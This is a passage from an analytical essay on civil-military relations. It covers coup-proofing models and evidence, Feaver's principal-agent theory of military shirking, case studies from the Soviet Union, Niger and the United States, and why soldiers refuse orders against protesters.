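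The Soviet period is also hard to explain with Huntington's theory. The Communist Party relied on subjective control, closely supervising and indoctrinating the army, and for decades the army did not try to take power. After the party and its political officers had gone, most officers still told pollsters that the army should stay out of politics. If those answers were sincere, an army can learn to accept civilian rule without the autonomy that Huntington thought necessary.

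### The Soviet army in August 1991

The hardest case for Taylor's theory is the attempt to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, because the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, took part. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), the ringleader appears to have been Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB. Yazov said his main aim was to act before 20 August, when several Soviet republics planned to sign a treaty that would have weakened the central government.

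Taylor counts this as the one case of military intervention in the Soviet period. He argues that some officers broke with the army's traditions because the state itself was collapsing, as a few had done in 1917. In his view, the attempt failed largely because high-ranking officers were unwilling to use force against civilians who opposed it. *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup*, a 2011 column in The Moscow Times, likewise argues that officers who defied orders to shoot deserve more credit than they have received.

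Naunihal Singh argues that the plotters gave up because they expected their soldiers to disobey. The two accounts are compatible, but they differ over what motivated individual officers, and the timing of each refusal could help tell them apart. An officer who refused in the first hours, when the plotters seemed to be in charge, was probably acting on conviction, while one who refused on the last day may have been joining the winners.

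Recent experience had also given officers a selfish reason to refuse. The army had used force against civilians in Tbilisi in April 1989 and in Vilnius in January 1991, and its reputation had suffered both times. In 1993 the military newspaper *Red Star* complained that the army had repeatedly been "set up and betrayed". Taylor treats what officers learned from these events as part of the army's culture, but they could have learned to avoid blame without forming any view about who should rule.

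The polls can't settle this, because they began in 1992 and may partly reflect the coup's failure. *Military Herald* provides evidence from before August 1991, but its lack of articles on internal security shows only what officers were writing about. Troops and tanks also entered Moscow when Yazov sent them. The evidence that officers were reluctant to shoot civilians is therefore stronger than the evidence that they thought the army should never choose the country's leader.

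## How do rulers protect themselves from their own armies, and at what cost?

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites an estimate that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. A ruler who can't rely on his officers' beliefs to keep them obedient has to secure their obedience in other ways. *Coup-proofing* means taking measures that make officers less likely to attempt a coup, or less likely to succeed if they do. Many of these measures also make the army worse at fighting wars.

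### Is a stronger army more dangerous?

The guardianship dilemma seems to force a ruler who faces a serious threat either to build a strong army and risk a coup or to keep the army weak and risk defeat.

McMahon and Slantchev argue that this reasoning overlooks that the threat remains after a coup, and the officers who took power then have to deal with it. Syria had at least eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970, and its conflict with Israel continued throughout. An officer has less to gain from becoming president if he expects the enemy to overrun the country soon.

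Their model makes this precise. Let S be the army's strength, which depends on its resources and its general's skill, and let T be the strength of the threat, which can be foreign or domestic. The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1. A coup succeeds with probability S / (S + 1), and the army defeats the threat with probability S / (S + T). If the army wins, a loyal general enjoys a benefit b, while one who has taken power enjoys a benefit of 1. Losing either fight leaves him with nothing, and attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal if

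b × S / (S + T) ≥ [S / (S + 1)] × [S / (S + T)] − c.

McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25 and c at 0.3 in their illustrations. Suppose the army has a strength of 4. Against a small threat (T = 1), loyalty is worth 0.2 to the general and a coup is worth 0.34, so he rebels. Against a large threat (T = 4), loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup only 0.1, so he stays loyal. The larger threat reduces the value of both options, but it reduces the value of a coup more because a usurper has more to lose.

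A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore avoid a coup by choosing the right size of army. With these numbers and the best available general, he would want an army of strength 4 against the large threat, and he can safely have one. Against the small threat he would want a strength of 3 but can safely have only about 2.2, so he accepts a weaker army to stay in power.

In the model, coups happen only when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler wrongly expects a large threat, he may build an army with a size of nearly 4, and the general will use it against him after learning that the threat is small. If the ruler expects a small threat and is wrong, his army will have a size of 2.2 and stay loyal, but its chance of defeating the large threat will be 35 per cent instead of 50.

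The model predicts that coups are most likely after a long peace, when rulers and officers have little shared evidence about the dangers they face, and least likely in a long war. Piplani and Talmadge found that the risk of a coup falls the longer a conflict lasts, which fits this prediction but also fits simpler explanations, such as officers at the front having fewer opportunities to plot. Disagreement about a threat is hard to measure, so the model's central claim remains largely untested.

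The model also assumes that the army fights equally well whoever rules, so a general can't hope to win a war that the president is losing. Real officers often say they intervene because they think they can. McMahon and Slantchev mention that the soldiers who overthrew Mali's President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012 still had to deal with a Tuareg rebellion afterward. This illustrates their point that threats outlast governments, but the soldiers rebelled during the kind of emergency that should keep them loyal under the model. A serious threat probably deters officers from rebelling if they think the government is handling it as well as they could, and provokes them to rebel if they think they could do better.

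### Appointments, purges and rotation

A ruler can make officers less willing to rebel by choosing them from groups that already benefit from his rule. In the model, a general with a benefit (b) of 0.25 would use an army of strength 4 against the ruler when the threat is small, but one with a benefit of 0.425 would stay loyal. Relatives of the ruler are an extreme case, since many of them would lose everything if he fell.

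Saddam Hussein recruited heavily from Iraq's Sunni Arab minority for his security forces. South Africa's apartheid governments allowed only whites to serve in combat roles and confined other soldiers to jobs such as cooking and repairing equipment.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler does better to hire the most capable general from a privileged group and give him fewer resources, because the ruler must pay for weapons but not for skill. This challenges the view of many scholars that choosing officers for loyalty fills the army with incompetents, and the view of some that rulers want incompetent generals because they are less dangerous. The model's conclusion depends on the ruler being able to limit the general's resources, and on coups being the only form of disloyalty. But Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that capable armies are also dangerous because they can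 abandon a ruler and survive his fall.

Purges remove officers the ruler distrusts and leave the rest too weak or too frightened to attempt a coup. According to Sudduth's research review *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (2016), Philip Roessler found in 2011 that purging rival elites and members of their ethnic groups made coup attempts less likely in sub-Saharan Africa. But Roessler argues that rivals who would tend to attempt coups from within the security forces tend to start civil wars once they are expelled.

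A purge is also risky while it is under way, because officers who see it coming have a reason to strike first. Nawaz Sharif's dismissal of Pervez Musharraf in 1999 led to a coup within hours. Rulers who complete a purge may therefore be the ones who were already secure, which would make purges look safer in the statistics than they are for a weak ruler.

Rotation moves commanders to new posts before they can build a personal following among their troops. It also makes conspiracies harder to organise, since plotters need to trust one another and know which units will obey them. Saddam Hussein and Muammar al-Gaddafi both replaced or rotated officers frequently and stayed in power for decades, but they used so many other measures that their survival is weak evidence of the effect of rotation alone.

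### Political officers

Communist parties and some non-communist regimes have used loyalists called political officers to watch military commanders. These officers report through their own channels, often to the ruling party, so the regime can arrest suspected plotters before they act.

Matthews (2022), in *Don’t turn around, der Kommissar’s in town*, tested the effect of political officers on dictatorships between 1950 and 2010. He found strong evidence that they prevent coup attempts, but not that they help defeat those already under way. He attributes this to the regime scattering them across many units, where they can hear about plots but can't fight as an organised force. If the plotters keep their plans secret, the political officers are isolated and easy to overpower.

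Mozambique had a failed coup attempt in 1975, the year it became independent, and introduced political officers in 1978. It then went more than forty years without another attempt, despite a long civil war. But the ruling party, FRELIMO, also controlled jobs and promotions, and some researchers credit strong parties with preventing coups. Because political officers tend to work for such parties, it is hard to separate the effect of their surveillance from that of the party.

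### Pay and equipment

Gabriel Leon finds that coups are more common when military spending is low, which suggests that paying officers well gives them less reason to rebel. But money can also make a coup easier to carry out. Sudduth uses the term "coup-proofing" only for measures that make armies less able to rebel, and argues that extra resources may protect a ruler for a while but eventually worsen his position, because a better-equipped army is more dangerous if he later tries to cut its budget.

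Researchers disagree about whether better-funded armies are more likely to succeed when they attempt a coup. Sudduth cites a 2012 study by Jonathan Powell as evidence that they are, but McMahon and Slantchev say the same study found that higher spending did not make success more likely. They also point out that military budgets combine salaries and pensions, which make officers more content, with weapons and training, which make them stronger. A study that uses only the total can't show whether a ruler would be safer raising pay or buying tanks. Some weapons, such as submarines, are also of little use in a coup.

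### Counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means setting up separate armed bodies, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police force, to check the regular army. Plotters then have to win over or defeat people outside their own chain of command.

The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but does not make them less common (De Bruin 2018, *Preventing Coups d'état*). Her later book covers security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. It draws on more than 2,200 sources and records who supervised each force, how it was equipped and where it was deployed (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). These details matter because a force that exists only on paper, or answers to the army, can't stop a coup.

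Counterbalancing could stop coups by making it harder for plotters to coordinate, since officers from separate forces rarely meet. It could also give some soldiers a reason to fight. A new military government may disband the old ruler's guard, so its members could lose their jobs or worse if they give in. Most commanders want to join the winning side, but these guards have a reason to resist even when others are giving in. De Bruin compared the two explanations in sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that the incentive to resist mattered more.

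Creating a rival force is more dangerous for a ruler than already having one. De Bruin found that coup attempts become more likely in the year after a ruler creates such a force. The army may resent losing money and status to it, and officers planning a coup have a reason to act before the new force is ready.

The risk of a coup seems to depend on the type of force a ruler creates. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that new popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk in De Bruin's data, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Her case studies fit this only partly. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and kept power, while Modibo Keïta in Mali created a militia and was overthrown. But Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana was also overthrown, despite having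 created a presidential guard.

De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule out that the extra attempts occur because rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup. The timing of counterbalancing may therefore matter as much as the method. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, examines how failed coups affect counterbalancing and how dictators divide their security forces without provoking the army to retaliate. A failed coup could give a ruler an opportunity to do this, since it exposes disloyal officers and gives him an excuse to remove them. It also shows that part of the army wanted him gone, so a rise in counterbalancing afterwards could reflect fear as much as opportunity.

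Other studies disagree about how well counterbalancing works. The table below includes the coup model of Baker and colleagues and two studies that Sudduth summarises, one by Powell and one by Böhmelt and Pilster.

| Study | What it measures | Coup attempts | Success of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell (2012) | Size of paramilitary forces relative to the army | Fewer | Less likely |
| Powell (2012) | Number of separate military organisations | No effect | No effect |
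| Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) | Counterbalancing | Fewest at middling levels | No effect |
| De Bruin (2018) | Security forces that counterbalance the army | No fewer, and more after a new force | Less likely |
| Baker and colleagues (2026) | General index of coup-proofing | No clear effect | More likely |

The most surprising result is Baker and colleagues' estimate that raising every country's coup-proofing by one standard deviation would have increased the number of successful coups by more than 15 per cent, to about 200. Their data cover 5,076 country-years, of which 398 had coup attempts, including 173 with successful coups. The estimate leaves the total number of attempts unchanged because they assumed that coup-proofing affects only a regime's ability to survive. When they relaxed that assumption, they still found no clear effect on attempts.

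Baker and colleagues suggest that coup-proofing may be a symptom of weakness, because governments in danger adopt more of it. The evidence therefore does not show that rulers would be safer if they dismissed their guards. The model uses the previous year's level of coup-proofing, but this does not rule out the problem, because a regime that was weak last year is usually weak this year too.

If vulnerable rulers are the ones who counterbalance, coups against them should succeed more often. De Bruin finds that they succeed less often, which makes this result more convincing. Her finding about new forces is less convincing because the same bias could produce it. A coup researcher who reviewed her book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, agreed that counterbalancing does little to prevent coup attempts, and wanted to see whether her results on success would hold with other measures.

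Counterbalancing can also make a coup more violent, because a rival force's willingness to resist, which helps a ruler survive, can turn a quick takeover into a long fight. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that the risk is greater when the army has an armed rival. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war.

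### The cost in battle

An army needs commanders who take the initiative, know their troops and work closely with other units. Rulers who fear their officers often discourage these qualities because they are also useful in a coup. According to De Bruin, Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) and related work show that coup-proofing can make armies less effective on the battlefield.

Iraq under Saddam is the standard example. Sudduth, drawing on Talmadge and others, describes how Saddam promoted officers for loyalty, sometimes punished capable ones, limited training, and restricted communication between commanders. His intelligence services also watched his own forces. The army then struggled with complex operations in the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s and the Gulf War of 1991. Gaddafi used similar methods in Libya, and his army performed poorly against Chad, a much poorer country.

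Pilster and Böhmelt, whom Sudduth cites, compared opposing sides in military engagements between 1965 and 1999. The more an attacker relied on coup-proofing relative to the defender, the more soldiers it lost for each defender it killed. Countries that fear coups may also have weak armies because they are poor or badly governed, so coup-proofing may not explain the whole difference.

Rulers can relax these restrictions when they have to. McMahon and Slantchev report that Saddam loosened his controls during the war with Iran because his army was fighting for the survival of the state. North Vietnam's leaders, who had little fear of a coup, also relaxed their controls during their war with the United States. Both cases fit McMahon and Slantchev's claim that a grave and obvious threat allows a ruler to trust his army with more power.

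A 2015 study by Brown and colleagues, which Sudduth also summarises, found that governments that coup-proof their armies compensate for the resulting weakness by forming alliances and developing weapons of mass destruction. Sudduth adds that losing a war may do such a ruler little harm at home, since his officers are too weak to punish him for it. His soldiers and the population suffer most of the harm, which helps explain why a ruler might choose an army that loses wars.

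### Niger's presidential guard

Niger shows that the same guard can remove one ruler and save another. On 26 July 2023, members of the presidential guard surrounded the palace and detained President Mohamed Bazoum, elected two years earlier. His office said that day that the presidential guards had failed to win support from other forces and that the army and national guard were "ready to attack", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soldiers surround Niger’s president in what African organizations call a coup attempt*. Soldiers from both took up positions outside the state broadcaster.

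The attack never came, and the guard's commander, General Tchiani, took power. The army could have countered the guard, but the guard was already holding the president, and the other commanders had to decide whether to fight for a man who might not survive the attempt. Counterbalancing gives a ruler several armed forces, but it can't guarantee that any of them will take his side, and the one closest to him is also the best placed to seize him.

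In August 2026 the guard fought for Tchiani. According to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026), the mutineers outnumbered the guards sent to stop them and held part of the airbase in Niamey for hours, until Russia's Africa Corps intervened on the ground and from the air. Africa Corps has its Niger headquarters at the same airport and is believed to have only 200 to 300 people in the country. The Russian ambassador said its intervention was a main reason the mutiny failed. He had an interest in saying so, but several analysts gave a similar account.

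The guards' own interests can explain their behaviour in both years. Their commander became president in 2023, and by 2026 they were defending his government. New rulers from the regular army would have had good reason to disband them. This matches De Bruin's argument that counterweights resist coups because they fear what a new regime will do to them. A guard's loyalty may therefore depend on who would gain from the coup.

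The mutiny also counts against the idea that a serious threat keeps soldiers loyal. Niger's army was fighting jihadist groups that had reportedly killed at least 18 soldiers in one attack about a week earlier. Analysts told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that most of the mutineers had served in this war and that worsening security had driven them to act. Tchiani's government had promised to stabilise the country. Soldiers who blame their rulers for the deaths of their comrades may see a change of government as their best protection against the enemy.

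### Can a foreign patron keep an army loyal?

A foreign force has no obvious candidate for the presidency and few ties to the army's factions. Machines appeal as guards partly for the same reasons. But foreign troops serve their own government, which may withdraw them or demand something in return for their help.

Casey (2020), in *The Durability of Client Regimes*, studied all the autocratic regimes that depended on a great power between 1946 and 2010. Soviet support made these regimes more likely to survive, but support from the United States, France or Britain did not. Casey argues that this is because the Soviet Union imposed effective methods of coup prevention on its clients, while the Western powers left their clients' armies able to overthrow them.

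This would explain why large amounts of aid can fail to protect a ruler. Money and weapons from abroad strengthen an army without making it more loyal, unless the patron also changes how the ruler controls it. But Soviet clients may have differed from Western ones in other ways. Many had strong ruling parties, which could have helped the regimes survive without Soviet advice.

Niger's recent history partly fits Casey's findings, though his data end in 2010 and Bazoum was not an autocrat. Western countries had given Bazoum's government extensive military and development aid, but his own guard still overthrew him. Russia then helped save Tchiani by fighting the mutineers, whereas the Soviet methods Casey describes were meant to stop coups from starting. The Russian headquarters at Niamey's airport did not deter soldiers from seizing the base next to it.

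## How do officers resist civilian decisions without seizing power?

Even a government with no reason to fear a coup depends on its officers to advise it and carry out its decisions. The United States has never had a successful military coup, yet its National Defense University has given new generals and admirals a reading list with a unit on "Civilian Control Problems in the Last Twenty Years".

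In *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), the political scientist Peter Feaver extends the guardianship dilemma beyond coups, because civilians want a strong force that does only what they authorise. Coups are the worst failure of subordination, but even in a country without them, generals may be deciding which weapons it buys or how long it stays in a war.

### Methods of resistance

Officers usually know more than ministers about what an operation requires, and they can use this advantage to resist civilian decisions. When a president asks for options, they can present the one they prefer alongside two he would reject. When he asks what a mission would cost, they can give an estimate high enough to dissuade him. If they dislike an order, they can delay it with lengthy studies and wait for the minister to lose interest or leave office.

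Such resistance is hard to prove. In August 1992 an American general, Barry McCaffrey, told the Senate that stopping the war in Bosnia would take about 400,000 troops. NATO sent about 60,000 in 1995, but they went in to keep a peace that the parties had already signed, which was an easier job than stopping the fighting in 1992 would have been. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't by itself show that McCaffrey's estimate was inflated.

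Officers can also look for allies outside the chain of command. They may leak a document, brief sympathetic legislators, criticise a plan in public or let it be known that they might resign. All of these make a decision politically riskier for civilian leaders. The American system gives officers many chances to do this because Congress shares authority over the armed forces, and its committees ask senior officers for their personal views. A general who tells senators that the president's plan is a mistake may be trying to defeat it, or may simply be giving the opinion they asked for.

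### Feaver's agency theory

In economics, a *principal* hires an *agent* to do work that the agent understands better, as a car owner hires a mechanic. *Armed Servants* (Feaver 2005) treats civilians as the principal and the military as the agent. Civilians decide what they want, delegate the work and choose how closely to monitor it. Officers then either do what civilians asked, which the theory calls *working*, or *shirk*. A general who puts in long hours to defeat a policy is still shirking. If civilians discover shirking, they decide whether to punish it.

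Monitoring takes time and expertise, and it can slow the work down. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that, in Feaver's theory, civilians monitor less intrusively when these burdens are greater. It also describes the puzzle behind his argument, which is that the United States prevailed in the Cold War even though, by many of Huntington's own measures, American civilians never adopted objective control.

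An officer in this theory compares what he gains by shirking with the penalty he can expect. He complies if

d × p × c > g,

where g is his gain from having his own way, d is the chance that civilians detect the shirking, p is the chance that they punish it once detected, and c is what the punishment costs him. Suppose that he gains 10 from shirking and that punishment would cost him 40.

| Situation | Detection | Punishment if detected | Expected penalty | Officer's choice |
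|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate monitoring | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | Shirks |
| Closer monitoring | 0.7 | 0.4 | 11.2 | Complies |
| Certain detection, reluctant civilians | 1 | 0.2 | 8 | Shirks |

In the last row, civilians see everything, but the officer still disobeys because he doubts that they will act on what they see. Feaver used this kind of reasoning to explain the friction between American civilians and officers in the 1990s. Monitoring had become easier after the Cold War, but officers expected less punishment and disagreed more with what civilians wanted.

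Civilians can also reduce the gain from shirking by appointing officers who agree with them. If the gain falls from 10 to 7, the officer complies even under moderate monitoring. Sometimes civilians are better off tolerating shirking, for example if it harms them by 5 but closer monitoring would leave them worse off by 6.

The calculation leaves out officers who obey because they think it is right. *Principled Agents* (2017) revises the theory to include service culture, the values of each military branch. An officer who believes in obedience has a reason not to shirk even if nobody would notice, so two officers facing the same penalties may behave differently.

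Feaver doubts that his theory is useful in countries where coups are a real danger and officers are not used to submitting to civilians. *Agency Theory*, a paper on civil–military relations in Africa, argues that the theory is still valuable for analysis there. But a civilian who punishes an officer in such a country may provoke a coup, as Nawaz Sharif did when he dismissed Pervez Musharraf in 1999. Officers who know that civilians fear a coup will expect little punishment.

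### Gay service members, 1993

Bill Clinton promised during his 1992 campaign to let gay people serve openly in the American armed forces. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, opposed the plan. So did the heads of the services and Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. In July 1993 Clinton settled for "don't ask, don't tell", under which gay people could serve if they kept their sexuality secret. The ban on serving openly lasted until 2011.

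General Powell stated his views openly, so poor monitoring can't explain what happened. Under the theory, the explanation has to be that he expected little punishment, as in the last row of the table. Powell was a popular hero of the 1991 Gulf War, while Clinton had avoided the Vietnam draft and won office with 43 per cent of the vote. Clinton left Powell in his post until the general's term ended that September.

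*Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares this episode with President Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for defying him during the Korean War. MacArthur was also a popular hero, and Truman was a weak president at the time, so popularity alone does not protect a general. One difference is that the Joint Chiefs supported MacArthur's removal, while in 1993 they agreed with the general Clinton would have had to punish.

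Bessner and Lorber overstate the 1993 case when they say there is little doubt that both generals were insubordinate. Clinton had given his defence secretary six months to draft an order, so the Joint Chiefs had no final decision to disobey. Congress also has the constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces, and the services applied the compromise once it became law. Whether General Powell shirked depends on whether an officer may campaign against a policy that the president has announced but not yet ordered.

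### The Afghanistan review, 2009

After his assessment of the war in Afghanistan leaked, General McChrystal gave a speech in London publicly rejecting the kind of narrower strategy that Vice President Joe Biden favoured. According to Bob Woodward's book *Obama's Wars* (2010), President Obama complained that the military had really given him only one option. Woodward also reports that Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, tried to keep his deputy's plan for 20,000 troops from reaching the president.

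This case involved leaks, selective advice and public dissent. In December 2009 Obama agreed to send 30,000 of the 40,000 troops McChrystal had requested and announced that withdrawals would begin in July 2011. The generals got most of what they wanted, but not the open-ended commitment they preferred.

The theory offers a plausible explanation. Nobody publicly identified the leaker, so detection was unlikely. The London speech was easy to detect but brought McChrystal only a reprimand. Overruling or firing a wartime commander would have been politically damaging because most Americans think presidents should follow their generals' advice. Obama removed McChrystal in June 2010, after *Rolling Stone* magazine quoted him and his aides mocking civilian officials. By then the troop decision was settled, and another well-known general, David Petraeus, was available to replace him.

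But this explanation comes after the fact. Nobody measured how likely McChrystal thought punishment was, so a researcher can choose a value of p that fits whatever he did. A proper test would need evidence from surveys or private papers of what officers expected before they acted.

Risa Brooks's reading of the review also challenges the theory. She thinks military leaders neglected the political obstacles because they saw themselves as technicians. If so, McChrystal may not have thought he was resisting anyone, and a greater threat of punishment would not have changed his advice.

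### The right to be wrong

Feaver's theory measures an officer's conduct against what civilians want. Critics object that this treats honest professional advice as a kind of disobedience. A general who argues hard against a disastrous plan is doing his job, and a president who punishes him for it will get less candid advice next time. A related complaint on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva is that the classic studies, including Feaver's, concentrate on ensuring civilian control, when a government can firmly control its army and still make terrible decisions.

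Feaver replies that elected civilians have "the right to be wrong". Voters can remove a president for a bad decision, but they can't remove a general. If officers may block whatever they think is a mistake, they are making policy without having to answer for it. On this view, officers may argue as forcefully as they like before civilians decide, but must then carry out any lawful decision.

The historian Matthew Moten uses Feaver's phrase in *Is the Pentagon at War Against America's Presidents?*, a Texas National Security Review debate about a book by the journalist Mark Perry. Perry criticizes senior officers for failing to stand up to civilians. Moten responds that Perry never asks whether the world would be better if officers said "no" more often.

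The principle is hardest to accept when the officers are popular and the civilian is not. In 2020 the acting navy secretary, Thomas Modly, lost his job after members of Congress and serving and retired military personnel condemned his handling of a coronavirus outbreak on an aircraft carrier. In *Celebrating the Civilian's Right to be Wrong on Military Matters*, Liang accepts that the dismissal may well have been justified but argues that the principle still deserves defending.

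Feaver answers the objection about what officers owe, but his answer is less helpful to a president trying to find out whether they have met that obligation. A general who requests 40,000 troops is giving advice if he believes he needs them and shirking if he has padded the figure, and the president sees the same number either way. The president can ask other experts, which is a form of monitoring, but officers may take this as distrust.

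### Should officers resign in protest?

Resignation seems an honourable choice for an officer who can neither support a policy nor obstruct it. James Dubik, a retired American lieutenant general, defends it by arguing that senior officers share moral responsibility for how a war uses soldiers' lives, so an officer who expects a strategy to waste those lives should not have to help carry it out. The possibility that an officer will resign also makes his advice harder to ignore.

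The historian Richard Kohn argues that American officers should not resign in protest. Elected leaders have the authority to decide, so an officer does not betray his conscience by carrying out their decision. Another reason not to resign is that a public resignation rallies opposition, as Brooks points out. If protest resignations became common, presidents would start choosing generals who were unlikely to object, and would get worse advice.

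A general who tells the president that he will resign unless a policy changes is threatening a sanction, which Samuel Finer's scale of intervention classes as pressure or blackmail. A general can also retire without explanation, which threatens nobody. General David Allvin retired as head of the US Air Force in November 2025, about halfway through his term, and gave no reason. An Air Force spokesperson told CBS News, for *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*, that the defence secretary's office had not been involved. Outsiders can't tell whether Allvin was protesting, had lost a struggle or wanted to go.

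### The dispute over Hegseth's dismissals

Allvin retired at a time when unusually many military leaders were leaving. President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, have fired or pushed out more than two dozen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026). Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Charles Brown, in February 2025. In April 2026, during a war with Iran, Hegseth forced the army's chief of staff, General Randy George, to retire. Știrile ProTV's *„Curățenie” masivă la Pentagon*, a Romanian summary of New York Times reporting, says that Hegseth has removed or blocked the promotion of more than 80 generals and admirals. More than half of the officers affected by the dismissals are women or people of colour.

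Hegseth says that the president is choosing the leaders he wants, which is within his authority, and that the senior ranks were too large. In a speech on 30 September 2026, he said that officers who had not responded well to his reforms "no longer work here", as quoted in Vanguard's *US cut number of generals, admirals by 20%* (2026). He said that the media calls this a purge but he calls it "accountability".

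In November Hegseth told the Naval War College that a review had found "a stubborn undercurrent of passive-aggressive institutional resistance", according to Bloomberg's *Hegseth Orders Senior Military Schools to Focus on ‘Victory’*. This accusation closely matches Feaver's idea of shirking. But he also said some people there hoped to "wait out" Trump's term behind academic tenure, according to AND Magazine's *Pete Hegseth Address At U.S. Naval War College*, so he was speaking at least partly about professors rather than commanders.

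Rubel, a retired professor at the college, partly agrees in *The Hegseth Grenade*. He writes that the fundamental structure of its curriculum is more than fifty years old, that its leaders ignored his proposals, and that only a direct order could overcome the inertia. He also thinks some of Hegseth's changes replace one presumed ideology with another. His account supports the charge of inertia better than the charge of resistance, because a college that had long ignored its own professor was not necessarily defying Hegseth.

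Critics think Hegseth is selecting officers for their politics. Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin (2026) argue in *How Hegseth's Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military* that his effort to align the armed forces with his ideology threatens national security. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former navy pilot, described the removals as a purge of "a generation of great leaders". The army's civilian head, Dan Driscoll, resigned on 31 August 2026. Officials told the New York Times that he had warned Trump that the firings were harming morale and making soldiers doubt that promotions were fair.

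Some Republicans share these concerns. Senator Thom Tillis said Hegseth was "missing the mark on personnel", according to Salon's *Republican lawmakers increasingly concerned over Hegseth’s ideological military* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds was more open to the cuts and said they might have some validity if the aim was only to reduce an excess of senior officers. Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth, but House Republicans blocked them by 211 votes to 204, as reported alongside Defense Daily's *Trump Officially Nominates LaNeve To Be Army Chief*.

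There is little public evidence that the dismissed officers had resisted civilian decisions. General George's case comes closest. Salon reports that he clashed with Hegseth over Hegseth's attempts to block the promotions of four officers, two of them Black and two of them women. The New Republic, an opinion magazine hostile to Hegseth, relays a Washington Post report that George was fired for deliberately delaying the end of investigations into army aviators who had broken safety rules. Objecting to the blocked promotions would count as advice, unless George also obstructed Hegseth's decision. Stalling on an instruction to end the investigations would be shirking in Feaver's sense, even if the safety rules were sound.

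Feaver's theory implies that frequent dismissals should make officers more obedient by raising the chance of punishment. This works only if officers think obedience will protect them. Suppose an officer sees a 50 per cent chance of losing his post if he shirks and a 30 per cent chance even if he complies, because superiors may dislike his past views or associations. Shirking then adds only 20 percentage points to the risk. If he values his post at 40 and the gain from shirking at 10, the added risk is an expected loss of 8, which is less than the gain. Officers who believe what critics of the dismissals say about them may also keep honest objections to themselves.

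Civilian leaders have less need to punish officers if they appoint ones who agree with them, and the fight over General George's successor is partly about such appointments. Trump nominated General Christopher LaNeve, formerly Hegseth's senior military assistant. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said he was "very concerned" about the choice. A White House spokeswoman replied that Democrats were "playing politics with America's national security" (RedState, *White House*, 2026, an article on a conservative site that supports the nomination). The Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said he would also need to change the minds of one or two Republicans.

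It is unclear whether the Pentagon has carried out Hegseth's May 2025 order to cut the number of generals and admirals by 10 per cent. The armed forces had 831 when he gave the order and 851 by the end of July 2026. In his September speech Hegseth claimed a 20 per cent reduction, adding the 10 per cent of officers he said he had fired to a 10 per cent cut in posts. But the Los Angeles Times describes the 20 per cent as a target for 1 January 2027. When Myers (2026), in *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?*, asked about progress two months later, neither Hegseth's office nor the services would answer. The services may be deliberately delaying the cuts, or Hegseth's office may have approved enough promotions to offset the departures.

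## When do soldiers refuse to defend a ruler against protesters?

Soldiers sent to clear a square full of protesters have to decide within hours whether to obey, and everyone can see what they do. An American general, by contrast, can resist a decision for months by leaking information and delaying paperwork.

Autocrats usually order the army to act against protesters late. They rely first on the police and intelligence services, as the political scientist Eva Bellin explains in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012). When tens of thousands of people fill the streets, those forces can no longer cope, and the ruler needs the army's tanks and numbers. The army can then shoot, stand aside, change sides or split. *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics* (Nepstad, 2016) adds that troops may also shirk, desert or obey only some orders.

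The Arab uprisings of 2011 produced all of these outcomes. In *The Role of the Military*, the political scientist Zoltan Barany (2011) compares six of the uprisings. The regular army sided with the protesters in Tunisia and Egypt, split in Libya and Yemen, and fired on the crowds in Syria and Bahrain. All six rulers ordered their forces to suppress the protests, with lethal force if necessary, and the difference was whether the generals obeyed. Barany therefore rejects the view of some commentators that rulers fell where they could not bring themselves to have citizens killed.

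Nepstad cites Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's finding that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to bring about regime change if the military defected. This figure probably overstates the effect of defection, because soldiers are also more likely to abandon a ruler who is already losing.

### Why soldiers might refuse

Shooting protesters harms the army more when the crowd is large and peaceful. In Bellin's account, generals want to defend the country, keep order and protect their own institution, including its discipline and reputation. Firing on a few violent militants serves these aims, but an attack on thousands of peaceful people looks like a massacre, and soldiers who see their neighbours in the crowd may disobey or desert. Fear of desertion was one reason Iran's army declared itself neutral in the 1979 revolution.

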